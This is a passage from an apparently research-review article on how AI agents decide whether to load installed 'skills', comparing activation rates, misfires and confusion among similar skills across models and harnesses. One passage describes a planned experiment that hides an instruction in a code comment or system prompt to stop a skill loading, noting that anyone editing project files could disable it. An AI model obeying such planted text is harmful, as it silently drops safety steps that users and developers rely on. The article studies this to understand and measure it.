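Yin and colleagues found that, in the examples they examined, descriptions with blocks of trigger phrases used about 20 times as many tokens as plain ones, but they have not measured how common such blocks are. The spread was much smaller in one working setup with 18 skills, where each description took between 50 and 280 tokens.

Even that spread greatly changes how many descriptions fit in a catalogue of fixed size. A 2,000-token catalogue in Claude Code holds forty descriptions at 50 tokens each, but only seven at 280. When the catalogue overflows, one author's extra phrases can cause another author's rarely used skill to lose its activation condition, even if the two skills are unrelated.

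This is a common-pool problem, like overgrazing on shared land. An author who adds 200 tokens to a description gets whatever benefit they bring, but the tokens use up space shared by every skill in the catalogue. If other authors lengthen their descriptions too, they may all end up with the same relative chance of activation as before, in a catalogue that holds fewer skills. One author keeping a description short doesn't solve the problem, because others can use the space that frees up.

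The argument assumes that trigger phrases work, or at least that authors believe they do. The experiment by Gao and colleagues had mixed results. They shortened one marketing skill's description from 87 tokens to 32, mainly because its trigger phrases added nothing to its feature keywords. For many other skills, Claude Code needed some of the deleted text restored. An author can't tell which phrases matter by reading them, and leaving in a useless one has almost no downside for that author.

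Tuning can also make a description longer, because the easiest fix for a failed test request is to add its words to the description. Agent Skills warns that descriptions tend to grow this way and advises authors to look for the general category behind the failed request instead. For example, if "make a chart for the boss" fails, the author could extend the description to cover any request for a chart from tabular data.

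Yin and colleagues go further and argue that an agent can choose reliably only when fewer than 100 skills are installed. They infer this limit from research showing that models follow instructions less well as the number of instructions grows, and they acknowledge that nobody has measured it for skill descriptions. They also have an interest in the conclusion, because most of them work at SylphAI, which makes a coding agent, and their paper proposes a rival way to deliver skills. In their protocol, a user or agent loads a skill by typing its path, such as `@skills:deploy`, and only skills that a project lists in a special file put their descriptions into the context. This would reduce the competition for space, but a user or agent would have to know that an unlisted skill exists to load it. Padding is a problem whether or not their estimate is right, because the harnesses' own limits already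 make space scarce.

### The same words in a different model

A description that works well with one model may have almost no effect with another. *Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing* (2026) gave several combinations of model and harness the same 83 skills for finding flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. Each combination carried out 40 audits, and the number in which the agent loaded skills ranged from 0 to 40. Only GPT-5.5 in Codex used them consistently. DeepSeek-V4-Pro hardly loaded any in the harnesses it was tested with.

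The paper concludes that the model's capability is the main influence on whether skills load. Its results suggest that the choice of model matters a great deal, but models differ in training as well as capability, and some may have had more practice with skills. The results don't show that a more capable model always loads more skills. A more capable model can do more tasks unaided, so it has less need to load one.

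Updates to a model could therefore change activation in either direction. Anthropic warns that a skill that worked well last month may behave differently today, and recommends retesting skills with each new model. It distinguishes skills that give the model a new ability from skills that record a team's preferred way of working, and expects the second kind to stay useful for longer. Capable agents are also most likely to skip the second kind, so these skills may activate less often even while they remain useful.

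Forceful wording adds to this problem. A description does two things at once. It tells the agent which requests the skill is for, and it pushes the agent, gently or hard, towards loading it. A simple model separates the two:

$$p = \sigma(w + f + t), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $p$ is the probability of activation, $w$ is the model's general willingness to load skills, $f$ is how well the request fits the description, and $t$ is the force of the description's tone. The function $\sigma$ turns their sum into a probability. Suppose that $f$ is 2 for a suitable request and −1 for a near-miss, that forceful wording raises $t$ from 0 to 2, and that an update raises $w$ from −2 to 0. These numbers are invented, but they show how the parts interact:

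| Model | Tone | Suitable request | Near-miss request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Plain | 50% | 5% |
| Old | Forceful | 88% | 27% |
| New | Plain | 88% | 27% |
| New | Forceful | 98% | 73% |

With the old model, the author has a good reason to write "ALWAYS use this skill", because it raises activation on suitable requests from 50% to 88%, though it also causes some misfires. After the update, plain wording would achieve the same activation rate, and the forceful version makes the agent load the skill for almost three quarters of near-misses. Adding an exclusion, by contrast, lowers $f$ only for the near-miss. Real models may not follow this formula, and an update could just as well make a model less likely to load skills.

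The descriptions "Use when the user has a CSV file" and "You MUST use this whenever the user has a CSV file" state the same condition, but unlike equivalent conditions in a program, they may lead to different activation rates. The difference can change with every new model. An author could adjust the tone after each update to keep the rate steady. But a public skill has one description for every product that uses it, so wording strong enough for a model that rarely activates skills may be too strong for one that activates them often.

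## Relevant skills that are never loaded

*Silent non-activation* occurs when an agent doesn't load a relevant, available skill and nothing reports the omission. This can happen even when the skill's description is accurate and reaches the model intact. Published activation rates range from 0% to 100%, depending on the model, the harness and the tasks.

### Why misses go unnoticed

In the earlier example of the profit-margin column, an agent that skips `csv-analyzer` may overwrite the user's file. The column is still correct, so the user is satisfied. The user may not notice for weeks that the original is gone, and may never connect the loss with the skipped skill.

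The harness can't raise an error when the agent fails to load a relevant skill, because it has no test of its own for relevance. Its log may show which skills were available and which the agent loaded, but, as Lee and colleagues point out, deciding whether the agent should have loaded a skill requires a separate judgement about relevance. With 30 skills installed, nearly every request leaves about 30 unloaded, and most of those omissions are correct, so a reviewer would have to find the few that are wrong.

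Someone who sees only an agent's answers may not be able to tell that a skill was never loaded, either. *mimeo* (2026) describes a system that turns experts' public work into skills. When its agent had to choose whether to load them, it did so in only 5 of 16 runs. The answers still covered 97.9% of what the test checked for, compared with 95.7% when the same text was always in the agent's context. Some of the 11 omissions may have been reasonable, since a description of a researcher's agenda doesn't obviously apply to a code review.

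Misses also compound when a job needs several skills. Lee and colleagues give the example of four skills, each of which the agent loads with probability 0.6. If the four decisions are independent and the agent never goes back to correct an omission, the chance that it loads all four is

$$0.6^4 \approx 0.13$$

If a job needs four skills and the agent loads each with a probability of 0.5, independently of the others, it loads all four in about 6% of jobs. To load all four in 95% of jobs, it would need to load each skill almost 99% of the time.

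In practice, the agent's loading decisions are probably not independent. If it skips skills mainly on jobs that look easy, it may load all four on one job and none on the next. In that case, the chance of loading all four could be as high as 60%. Lee and colleagues plan to measure this by putting four tasks in one request and counting how often the agent loads all four matching skills.

### Vercel's test

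Vercel, the company behind the web framework Next.js, packaged the framework's documentation as a skill and tested coding agents on tasks that needed features too new to be in their training data. In 56% of cases, the agent never invoked the skill, according to Vercel's *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals*.

Vercel compared four setups. One had no documentation and another had the skill. A third added an instruction to explore the project and then invoke the skill. The last had no skill but put an index of the documentation in AGENTS.md, a project file that many harnesses load into the agent's context at the start of every session. Each piece of work had to build, satisfy automated code checks (lint) and pass tests of its behaviour:

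| Setup | Overall pass rate | Build | Lint | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No documentation | 53% | 84% | 95% | 63% |
| Skill | 53% | 84% | 89% | 58% |
| Skill and instruction to use it | 79% | 95% | 100% | 84% |
| Index always in context | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The instruction led the agent to invoke the skill in over 95% of cases, up from a lower share, and the pass rate rose by 26 percentage points. So the skill contained useful information that the agent had often failed to look up.

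Vercel doesn't name the model or give the number of runs. The test suite probably had 19 cases, because every pass rate matches a whole number of cases out of 19 (53% is 10, for example, and 79% is 15). If so, the instruction added five passes and the index another four. The apparent harm from the unused skill, a drop from 63% to 58% on the behaviour tests, would be a single case. The 56% figure doesn't fit 19 cases, so it may come from repeated runs or an earlier version of the suite.

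Missed activations don't fully explain why the skill alone didn't raise the pass rate, because the agent did invoke it in the other 44% of cases. If the skill had helped as much in those cases as it did with the instruction, the pass rate should have risen by about 12 points. That is only two cases out of 19, so chance could have hidden the gain. The agent may also have opened the documentation mostly for tasks it could already do.

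The wording of the instruction mattered too. When Vercel told the agent that it "MUST invoke the skill", the agent relied on the documentation and missed details of the project. In one case it wrote the web page correctly but left out a change to the configuration file. Telling it to explore the project before invoking the skill avoided this mistake.

The index is a list of file paths, and the agent still has to choose a file and open it, so Vercel isn't quite right that the index succeeds by removing the decision to look something up. But the agent sees many specific file names instead of the skill's one general description, along with an instruction to prefer retrieved documentation to what it remembers. The test changed both at once, so we can't tell from it which mattered more.

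An index like this also takes up a lot of context. Vercel compressed its index from 40 KB to 8 KB, but that is still roughly 2,000 tokens, as much as Claude Code allows for its entire catalogue in a 200,000-token window. A project has room for an index of its main framework, but not for one of every skill it has installed. Yin and colleagues report that teams paste shared procedures into AGENTS.md to avoid depending on activation. They doubt that this makes agents follow the procedures reliably, because text near the start of a long conversation loses influence as the conversation grows.

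### How often agents load the right skill

Vercel tested one skill, whereas Han, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested 79 in *SKILL-USE*, using 177 tasks in areas such as software, databases, document processing and security. They chose the skills mainly from a pool of about 105,000 on GitHub, keeping those with rules that a capable model wouldn't follow on its own. For example, a skill might require limiting requests per user, where a model would normally limit them per network address. The tasks read like ordinary requests and don't hint at the procedure.

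Their measure of activation, Trigger, has an exact definition. For a target skill $s$ and a run with output $y$, whose record of actions is $\tau$,

$$g(y; s) = \mathbb{I}[\text{Retrieve}(s) \in \tau]$$

The indicator $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the agent retrieved the skill's procedure at some point and 0 if it didn't. A program can compute this from the log. Han and colleagues wrote each task to fall within its skill's scope, which avoids the difficult question of whether the skill was relevant.

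They ran eight models in two harnesses. The average value of Trigger is the share of runs in which the agent loaded the right skill:

| Model | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.2% | 96.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96.6% | 83.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.0% | 88.1% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 83.3% | 86.4% |
| Qwen3.6-Max | 44.6% | 68.4% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 33.7% | 70.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 32.4% | 65.0% |
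| GLM-5.1 | 32.4% | 70.6% |

Four of the models failed to load the skill in more than half of their runs in Claude Code. With the same tasks and skills, their loading rates were 24 to 38 points higher in Codex, while both Claude models did worse there. A model's loading rate therefore means little unless the harness is also named.

The weaker results come from failing to recognise that a skill applies, not from an inability to use it. In Claude Code, GLM-5.1 lagged far behind Claude Opus 4.8 only in this recognition. Once it had loaded a skill, it followed 63.8% of the required steps (weighted by importance), the same as Opus. Even the best models left out more than a third of the required steps after loading a skill, so a high activation rate doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow the skill's instructions.

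Han and colleagues ran each combination of task and model twice in Codex to separate the decision to load a skill from the work of following it. In one run, the agent saw the skill's name, description and file path, and had to open the file itself. In the other, the skill's full procedure was preloaded into the agent's instructions. Preloading raised scores most for models that rarely loaded skills themselves and hardly changed them for models that nearly always did. When the agent used the skill in both runs, its two scores were close.

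Han and colleagues conclude that most of the loss occurs when the agent decides whether to open the file. Their scoring may exaggerate the gain from preloading, since a run earns credit for following a skill only if it first counts as a trigger. They define a trigger as retrieving the procedure, which an agent that already has it doesn't need to do. But the comparison of runs that triggered under both preloading and on-demand loading avoids this problem, and it supports their conclusion that on-demand loading does little harm after the agent has opened the file.

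The gains were largest for skills with abstract names, such as `tdd` and `structured-autonomy-plan`. Skills with useful keywords in their names gained little, and some did worse. An author can't preload a skill in someone else's harness but can at least give it a descriptive name.

Preloading every skill would use too much context. In a sample of more than 700,000 public skills, the typical SKILL.md has about 1,200 tokens. Thirty files of that size would take up about 36,000 tokens, compared with 1,500 to 3,000 for a catalogue of the same skills.

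**Library size.** Han and colleagues also installed the target skill in Claude Code by itself and then with 9, 19 or 29 randomly chosen others. Most models loaded it reliably when it was the only skill and less reliably when there were ten. Increasing the library to as many as 30 skills made little further difference. In the larger libraries, most failures occurred because the agent loaded no skill. It chose a wrong skill in no more than a few percent of runs, usually one with a broad description, such as `software-architecture`.

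This pattern is surprising if activation works like a search, because more candidates should then lead to more wrong choices. Perhaps an agent is more likely to notice a description on its own than the same text in a list of ten. The random selection also made wrong choices unlikely, because few of the other skills would have resembled the target. A user with five overlapping spreadsheet skills might get quite different results.

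Much larger libraries can disrupt an agent in other ways. *When Agents Fail* (2026) compared runs with 200 and 900 visible skills, using a measure that combines a normal exit with valid output. The larger library lowered the average by 26.7 points in OpenCode and raised it by 6.4 points in Pi, another open-source harness. These completion rates don't show whether the agents loaded the right skills, but they are further evidence that the harness affects how well an agent handles a long list.

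### Different tasks, different rates

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsBench*, tested whether skills help agents with 87 tasks, most of which would take a human specialist at least an hour. They ran each task three times in each of 18 combinations of model and harness, with and without skills people had selected for it. The skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%.

The agent still had to decide whether to load the skills supplied with the task. Li and colleagues counted a run as using skills if the agent read or invoked at least one of them, ignoring skills built into the harness. The share of runs that met this standard ranged from 46.4% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite in the open-source harness OpenHands to 99.2% for GPT-5.5 in Codex. Many tasks came with several skills, and a run counted even if the agent loaded one and missed the rest, so the share of runs in which agents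 loaded everything they needed was probably lower.

Li and colleagues found that agents loaded none of the supplied skills in 27% of runs across all 18 combinations, even though a person had picked out the right ones. They conclude that finding skills is "usually not the bottleneck", since agents often fail after loading one, but the 27% rate suggests that finding skills is still a substantial problem.

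The effect of these misses on pass rates seems to vary. Gemini 3.1 Pro in OpenHands loaded a skill in 54.0% of its runs and passed 68.7% of those. Going by the published totals, it passed about 34% of the rest, almost exactly its rate when no skills were available. In Google's own harness, Gemini CLI, the same model loaded skills in 90.4% of runs, and its overall pass rate was 8 points higher than in OpenHands. Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code passed about 55% of the runs in which it loaded nothing, well above its 43.0% when no skills were available, so it was probably skipping skills on tasks that were easier for it.

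Comparisons like these can mislead because the agent chooses when to load a skill. The review *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (2026) describes research on 17 models in which a model could do better in runs where it retrieved a skill than in runs where it didn't, even when a paired comparison on the tasks where it retrieved one showed it doing worse with the skill than without. To measure the effect of not loading a relevant skill, researchers need to run the same task with and without it.

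*Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing* found the widest spread in how often agents loaded skills. Its agents were not told to use the audit skills. In Codex, GPT-5.5 loaded skills in all 40 audits and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in none. GPT-5.5 still loaded only 27 of the 83 available skills. Gemini 3.5 Flash in Antigravity, Google's harness, loaded skills in 13 audits, and GLM-5.1 in OpenCode did so in 3.

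Some combinations of model and harness appear in more than one of these studies, which makes it possible to see how much the tasks matter:

| Model and harness | Skill-Use | SkillsBench | Smart-contract audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 96.6% | 99.2% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 96.6% | 68.2% | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code | 94.0% | | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro in Codex | 65.0% | | 0% |
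| DeepSeek-V4-Pro in Claude Code | 32.4% | | 0% |

Only GPT-5.5 behaved consistently across Skill-Use and SkillsBench. Opus 4.7 failed to load the relevant skill in about 6 of 177 Skill-Use runs but loaded no skill in 83 of 261 SkillsBench runs, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Opus 4.8 almost always loaded a skill in Skill-Use but never loaded one in SkillsBench.

Several differences between the studies could contribute. Han and colleagues favoured skills with specific names when selecting candidates, so `postgres-migration-patterns` would rank above a short generic name. They also wrote each task to fit one skill, whereas SkillsBench contributors had to use skills written independently of the tasks. Descriptions in Skill-Use may therefore match the requests more closely than usual. SkillsBench also counts a run as a miss if the only skill the agent used was built into the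 harness, even if that skill covered the same subject.

An agent may also be less likely to load a skill when it is confident it can do the task without one. Opus 4.8 can begin auditing a contract at once, and it found 62 of the 120 known flaws without any skills. In Claude Code, the large number of installed skills may also have pushed some descriptions out of the catalogue. None of the studies tested these explanations against each other.

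Opus 4.7's 97% activation rate comes from one set of tasks, and a user whose work resembles SkillsBench should expect a much lower rate. The smart-contract study's conclusion that the model matters far more than the harness looks too general. It rests partly on DeepSeek-V4-Pro loading almost nothing in three harnesses, but in Skill-Use the same model loaded skills twice as often in Codex as in Claude Code.

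### Newer models

Most of these rates come from models that companies have since replaced. Some evidence suggests that newer models load skills more often. *Learning by Doing* (Chalef, Evans and colleagues, 2026) tested three small or inexpensive models, GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, on customer service for a bank, programming with simulated apps, and office administration. The agents read at least one skill in 93% to 100% of runs, depending on the model, its reasoning effort and the tasks.

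By contrast, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an earlier model in the same line, loaded a skill in only 40.7% of its runs in the experiment by Liu and colleagues. But the setup by Chalef and colleagues also made the skills easier to remember, by listing them in the system prompt and giving the agent a dedicated `read_skill` tool alongside the tools for the task. The skills came from a stronger model's successful attempts at the same tasks, so their descriptions probably fitted the requests unusually well. Chalef and colleagues work for Zep, which sells the service that produced the skills.

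The read rate also counts a run if the agent reads any skill, even an unsuitable one. In the office tasks, the agents chose from an average of 44 skills, and in some runs they read only skills derived from other tasks. Those runs passed 28% to 47% of the time, compared with 63% to 83% when the agent read the skill made for its task. The tasks with a skill of their own were mostly easier, so the gap isn't a fair measure of how much the right skill helped. Still, a read rate near 100% can include many runs in which the agent never opened the best skill.

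In the office tasks, Claude Haiku 5.5, a newer model, read no skill in 4% to 7% of runs at low and medium reasoning effort. Only 16% to 18% of those runs passed, compared with about 45% overall. Hard or unusual tasks may have led the model both to skip the skills and to fail, and Chalef and colleagues say they can't tell from their results whether reading a skill was necessary for the improvement.

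Two larger tests are under way, but neither has results yet. Dong, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SkillBuffBench*, plan to run 11 current models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, in each of four harnesses. They will compare agents with no skills, agents with skills selected by a person, and agents that must choose from an installed library. Because every model runs in every harness, they can separate the effect of the model from that of the harness better than most earlier studies.

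Dong and colleagues treat the difference in score between agents given selected skills and agents given an installed library as the effect of having to find the right skill. This may underestimate the effect, because SkillsBench found that agents also ignore skills a person has selected for them, and those misses would lower the score in both conditions. Dong and colleagues will record which skills each agent loads, so they can check for this. Their benchmark has only four tasks so far, with three runs of each per condition, which is too few to detect a modest difference.

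The study by Lee and colleagues will use Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol and repeat each basic task 60 times, which should give much more precise rates. However, they will keep a set of tasks and skills only if Sonnet 5.5 in Claude Code loads the right skill in all 60 trials. If it misses once, they will look for a problem and may rewrite the task or the skill. This makes sense for an experiment on what makes activation worse, because it starts from a case where activation works. But the basic rate for Sonnet 5.5 in Claude Code won't measure how often the model misses skills that nobody has adjusted for it.

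One of their planned experiments examines how instructions that a skill's author can't see can keep the skill from loading. They will add the sentence "Do not use skills or tools for this if you can do it yourself" in five places, including a code comment and the system prompt. If a code comment is enough to suppress a skill, anyone who can edit a project's files could disable the skill without changing its description.

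### What a miss costs

Failing to load a relevant skill may do no harm if the agent can already do the task. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* describes SkillApt, a method that assesses whether a skill is worth loading as well as whether it is relevant. SkillApt cut the activation rate from 100% to 31.5%. The lower rate is a benefit if the skipped skills wouldn't have improved the work.

This reasoning does not hold for skills that carry a safety or compliance procedure. Suppose a skill requires the agent to remove customers' names before it puts a spreadsheet into a report. The report reads just as well without that step, so neither the agent nor the user has any sign that the skill was needed. A test that measures only whether the agent completed the task would count the run as a success. At Opus 4.7's 96.6% activation rate in Skill-Use, an agent that prepared 1,000 such reports would skip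 the skill in about 34 of them.

The smart-contract study comes closest to measuring this cost, because its skills serve a security purpose and the contracts have known flaws. The table shows how many of the 120 flaws each agent found:

| Model and harness | Audits with a skill loaded | Flaws found without skills | Flaws found with skills available |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 40 of 40 | 79 | 97 |
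| GLM-5.1 in OpenCode | 3 of 40 | 36 | 41 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code | 0 of 40 | 62 | 64 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro in Codex | 0 of 40 | 34 | 32 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro in Claude Code | 0 of 40 | 32 | 29 |

In the last three rows, the agent loaded nothing, and the number of flaws it found still changed by two or three in either direction. GPT-5.5 found 18 more flaws, so its improvement is probably real. Without the skills it would have missed those flaws, and its audit reports would have looked just as complete.

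Opus 4.8 might have improved by a similar amount if it had loaded the skills, but it never did, so the experiment can't show this. A follow-up that preloaded the skills would settle the question. The skills also helped the agent find flaws, which was its assigned job, and that isn't quite the same as imposing a safeguard on some other job.

In Skill-Use, the four models that seldom loaded skills in Claude Code followed a little over a third of a skill's required steps by luck or general good practice when they hadn't loaded it, compared with 58% to 64% when they had. The first figure is a rough estimate, calculated from the activation rates and the shares of steps that Han and colleagues report for all runs and for runs with the skill loaded. The same calculation shows no consistent difference in how often agents avoided actions that the skill prohibits.

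The estimate is approximate, since the paper's overall scores for three of these models differ between its tables, and the tasks on which an agent skips a skill may not be typical. It also covers skills of all kinds. But it suggests that agents that miss a skill mainly omit steps, and that missing it has less effect on whether they take prohibited actions. Many safety procedures are extra steps, such as making a backup, running a check or asking for approval, and agents seem to leave these out when they haven't read the skill.

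When failing to load a skill would matter, Lee and colleagues suggest that a developer either supply the procedure directly or require the agent to load the skill. If the procedure is supplied directly, the agent doesn't have to decide whether to load it, but the text takes up space in every session. A written requirement helps, but the agent may still ignore it. Vercel's instruction brought activation to just over 95%.

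## Skills loaded for requests they do not fit

An agent that loads skills readily will sometimes load one that doesn't fit the request. This can happen in two ways. In the first, no installed skill fits, and the agent loads one anyway. Suppose a user asks it to update the formulas in `budget.xlsx`, and it loads `csv-analyzer`. Following that skill's procedure, the agent computes results with a Python script and writes them to a new file. The user may get a second spreadsheet of fixed numbers, while the formulas in `budget.xlsx` are still wrong.

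In the second case, a suitable skill is available, but the agent loads a competing one. Suppose the user also has `spreadsheet-helper`, described as "Use for any spreadsheet task", and asks for a profit-margin column in `q4_results.xlsx`. Either skill can add the column, but only `csv-analyzer` includes an instruction to leave the original file unchanged.

The `csv-analyzer` author can make the first kind of misfire less common by describing the skill more precisely. The second kind also depends on descriptions that other people wrote, sometimes to attract requests.

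### Leaving a skill alone

Han and colleagues tested whether agents leave a skill unused when it doesn't apply. They wrote 53 tasks that share a topic with a skill but don't need its procedure, and gave them to six models in Claude Code. The models that scored highest for loading and following the right skills tended to score lowest for restraint.

On 44 of the tasks, all six models made the same choice. They left the skill alone when the request contained a clear sign that it didn't apply, such as the name of a different framework. They all loaded it for some requests for documents on the skill's topic. The differences between models come from the other nine tasks, with labels such as `go_release_note` and `python_email`:

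| Model | Misfires on the nine disputed tasks |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 |
| GLM-5.1 | 2 |
| The other three models | 0 |

The most and least restrained models therefore differ by seven tasks out of 53, or 13 percentage points, which gives little basis for ranking them.

Han and colleagues conclude that loading a suitable skill and leaving an unsuitable one alone are separate abilities, but a model's general willingness to load skills could explain much of the same pattern. In the formula $p = \sigma(w + f + t)$, a model with a greater willingness $w$ loads more skills for both suitable requests and near-misses. This fits Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which almost always loaded the right skill on suitable tasks. It fits GLM-5.1 less well, because that model seldom loaded the right skill yet wrongly loaded one on two tasks that three other models got right. GLM-5.1 seems to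 be worse at telling suitable requests from unsuitable ones.

Near-misses can outnumber suitable requests, so even a modest misfire rate matters. Suppose 20 requests need `csv-analyzer` and 100 are near-misses. If the agent loads the skill for 95% of the first group and 20% of the second, it loads it correctly 19 times and wrongly 20 times. About half of the loads are wrong, even though the agent loads the skill for nearly every request that needs it.

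*SkillCoach* (Zhu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) found more restraint, with most of the models tested choosing no skill when none applied, even when related skills were available. The difference may come from the setup, which asked each model to name the suitable skills, or none, without doing the task. A model may make this choice more carefully when asked directly than when it is in the middle of a task.

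### Calling tools that cannot help

The same problem occurs with tools, where it is harder to correct. An agent can ignore an unsuitable skill after reading the procedure and noticing the mismatch, but by the time it notices that it called the wrong tool, it may already have sent an email or changed a record.

*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao et al., 2025) introduced a widely used benchmark for tool calls. In its irrelevance test, the model receives a request and a set of tools that cannot serve the request. The model passes if it explains that no tool fits or answers in ordinary text. According to *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026), leading models passed 80.2% of these cases on average, so they called an unsuitable tool about one time in five. Error rates among open-source models reached 37.5%.

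A year earlier, *When2Call* (2025) had described the irrelevance test as beginning to saturate, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 80.2%. A few models may have scored close to the maximum while others scored lower. When2Call made the test harder by using questions that resemble the unsuitable tool more closely, and by requiring the model to avoid the call and also choose the right one of four kinds of behaviour. Even large models struggled with it. Simple training on such examples could also make a model too cautious.

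The difficulty of these tests depends heavily on which unsuitable tools they include. *Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?* (2026) points out that most tests pair requests and tools at random, so the details of the request rarely fit the tool's parameters. The paper hypothesizes that models are much more likely to call an irrelevant tool when the details do fit. For example, the request "Delete the `price` column from `sales.csv`" supplies valid values for both parameters of `summarize_column(file, column)`, although that tool can't delete anything. If the hypothesis is right, random pairing makes models look more careful than they are with a set of related tools.

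Training can make a model worse at holding back when no tool fits. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes a small model trained on 14,999 public examples of agents at work, all of which included a tool call. The training data also had added requests that needed no tool, but none where a tool looked suitable and wasn't. The trained model scored 75.0 on irrelevance. Adding these near-misses raised the score to 89.6, about where it had been before any of this training, but made the model worse at asking for confirmation before using unfamiliar tools.

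Software can also try to block unsuitable calls before they run. Malagnino, Liang and colleagues (2026) found in *T-Lens* that blocking the calls a model is uncertain about misses many unsuitable ones, because models often make them with confidence. Their method also examines the model's hidden state, the numbers it computes internally, for signs of whether the tools apply. On two further benchmarks, it prevented 55% and 17% of inappropriate calls, compared with at most 23% and 13% for other methods that need no extra model calls. A model can therefore make a call even when its hidden state contains evidence against it, but the 17% result shows that this evidence is not yet a reliable safeguard.

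### Choosing between similar skills

Li (2026) studied the second kind of misfire in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*. Li gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini a list of skills and a request, and told them to reply with the identifier of one skill, so every error was a choice of the wrong skill. Li wrote each request to need a particular skill, such as `calculate_sum`, and then added competing skills with similar descriptions but different functions, such as `compute_average`.

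GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini chose correctly every time, even from 20 skills, when no skill had a similar competitor. Adding one competitor per skill lowered accuracy by 7 to 30 percentage points, and adding two lowered it by 17 to 63. With ten original skills and two competitors for each, GPT-4o chose correctly 70% of the time. GPT-4o-mini did so 37% of the time, barely better than picking at random from the three similar skills. Because competitors also make the list longer, Li compared lists of equal length and found that accuracy was 18 to 30 points lower for ten pairs of similar skills than for 20 distinct ones.

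Li generated the skills from templates, and both models date from 2024, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current agents. The comparison at equal length is still good evidence that similarity by itself causes errors.

Kang (2026), in *SkillSeam*, tested what happens when someone changes one property of a skill collection and leaves the rest alone:

| Change to the collection | What Kang counted | Before | After |
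|---|---|---|---|
| Replace an unrelated skill with a synonym of the main one | Requests for which the synonym became the main skill | 0 of 32 | 15 of 32 |
| Let two skills claim the same two operations | Audits that reported a conflict | 0 of 16 | 14 of 16 |
| The same change | Ordinary runs that broke the assigned ownership | 0 of 32 | 3 of 32 |
| Replace yes/no triggers with bland labels | Runs with a routing conflict | 3 of 32 | 30 of 32 |

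For the first test, Kang kept the main skill, `expense-core`, identical in both versions and its companion the same length. Each pair of requests had the same meaning, such as "record one personal expense" and "log one personal purchase". After the change, the difference in wording alone determined which skill the agent chose in 8 of the 16 pairs. In 12 of the 32 runs, the agent read both skills. These diversions matter only if one procedure is better than the other, for example if only one includes an instruction to keep receipts.

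The 14 conflicts in 16 audits mainly show that the agent could see the overlap, because Kang asked it outright whether two skills claimed the same operation. The agent also read the wrong skill first in 8 of the 16 audits, as often as if it had chosen at random. In ordinary work, the overlap caused trouble in only 3 of 32 runs, few enough to be due to chance.

The last test, which compared yes/no triggers with bland labels, has the clearest result. A yes/no trigger is a question the agent can answer from the request, such as whether the user wants to record an expense. With a bland label, such as "helps with scheduling", the agent has to work out which requests the skill covers. With bland labels, 27 more runs had a conflict, and none improved. The agent also loaded 3.7 times as much skill text, which suggests that it opened several skills before settling on one. Accuracy fell by only 3.1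 points, or one task out of 32, so measuring only the finished work would have missed nearly all of the change.

By then, Kang had already made four other harmful changes to the collection, including adding a synonym and removing a boundary between skills. Bland labels might cause fewer conflicts in a collection without other problems.

Kang, the sole author, was testing principles from his own studio's guide to organising skills. The samples are small, and the main series of tests used one model and one random seed. An earlier attempt at the synonym and overlap tests, with 30 runs per version, didn't trigger the failures, and Kang then redesigned the tests to provoke them. The redesigned tests show that a synonym or an overlap can divert an agent, but not how often this happens to users. The recorded model cost was about seven cents, so repeating the tests with other models would be cheap.

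### Library size and close rivals

Findings seem to conflict on whether a larger library leads to more wrong choices. Han and colleagues tested libraries of up to 30 skills and found that agents rarely loaded a wrong one. Kang found no trend between 4 and 64 skills, with accuracy staying between 89% and 92%. But in Li's main experiment, accuracy fell from more than 90% with 20 skills to about 20% with 200.

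The number of close rivals explains much of this disagreement. Li drew the skills at random from a pool of 200, made up of 40 categories with five skills each. In a library of $n$ skills, the expected number of others from the same category as a given skill is

$$m = 4 \cdot \frac{n-1}{199}$$

This gives about 0.4 rivals per skill in a library of 20 skills, 2 in a library of 100 and 4 in a library of 200. Li's larger libraries therefore also had more rivals for each skill. The random additions by Han and colleagues probably included few close rivals.

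Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Agent Skills*, varied size and similarity separately, using tasks and skills from SkillsBench. They asked two agents to choose suitable skills without doing the task, and measured what share of the chosen skills were the ones marked as correct:

| Other skills in the pool | 5 skills in total | 100 skills in total |
|---|---|---|
| Dissimilar to the correct skill | 78.9% | 77.8% |
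| Chosen at random | 78.1% | 69.8% |
| Similar to the correct skill | 53.1% | 43.7% |

A pool of five similar skills was much harder than a pool of 100 dissimilar ones. Pool size had some effect when the skills were random or similar, but almost none when they were dissimilar.

Zhu and colleagues went much further, with up to 50,000 real skills as distractors. Their models could search the library and read candidates before choosing. If $G$ is the set of correct skills and $\hat{S}$ the set the model chose, the score is

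$$F_1 = \frac{2\,|\hat{S} \cap G|}{|\hat{S}| + |G|}$$

A model that picks only the one correct skill scores 1, and a model that also picks one distractor scores about 0.67. Zhu and colleagues define selection as degraded when the average score falls by at least 0.10 and doesn't recover in larger libraries. They define it as collapsed when the model almost never finds a correct skill, which in practice meant that it chose no correct skill for 80% of requests.

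| Model | Distractors at which selection degrades | Distractors at which it collapses | Score with 50 unrelated distractors | Score with 50 very similar distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | About 195 | Not by 50,000 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
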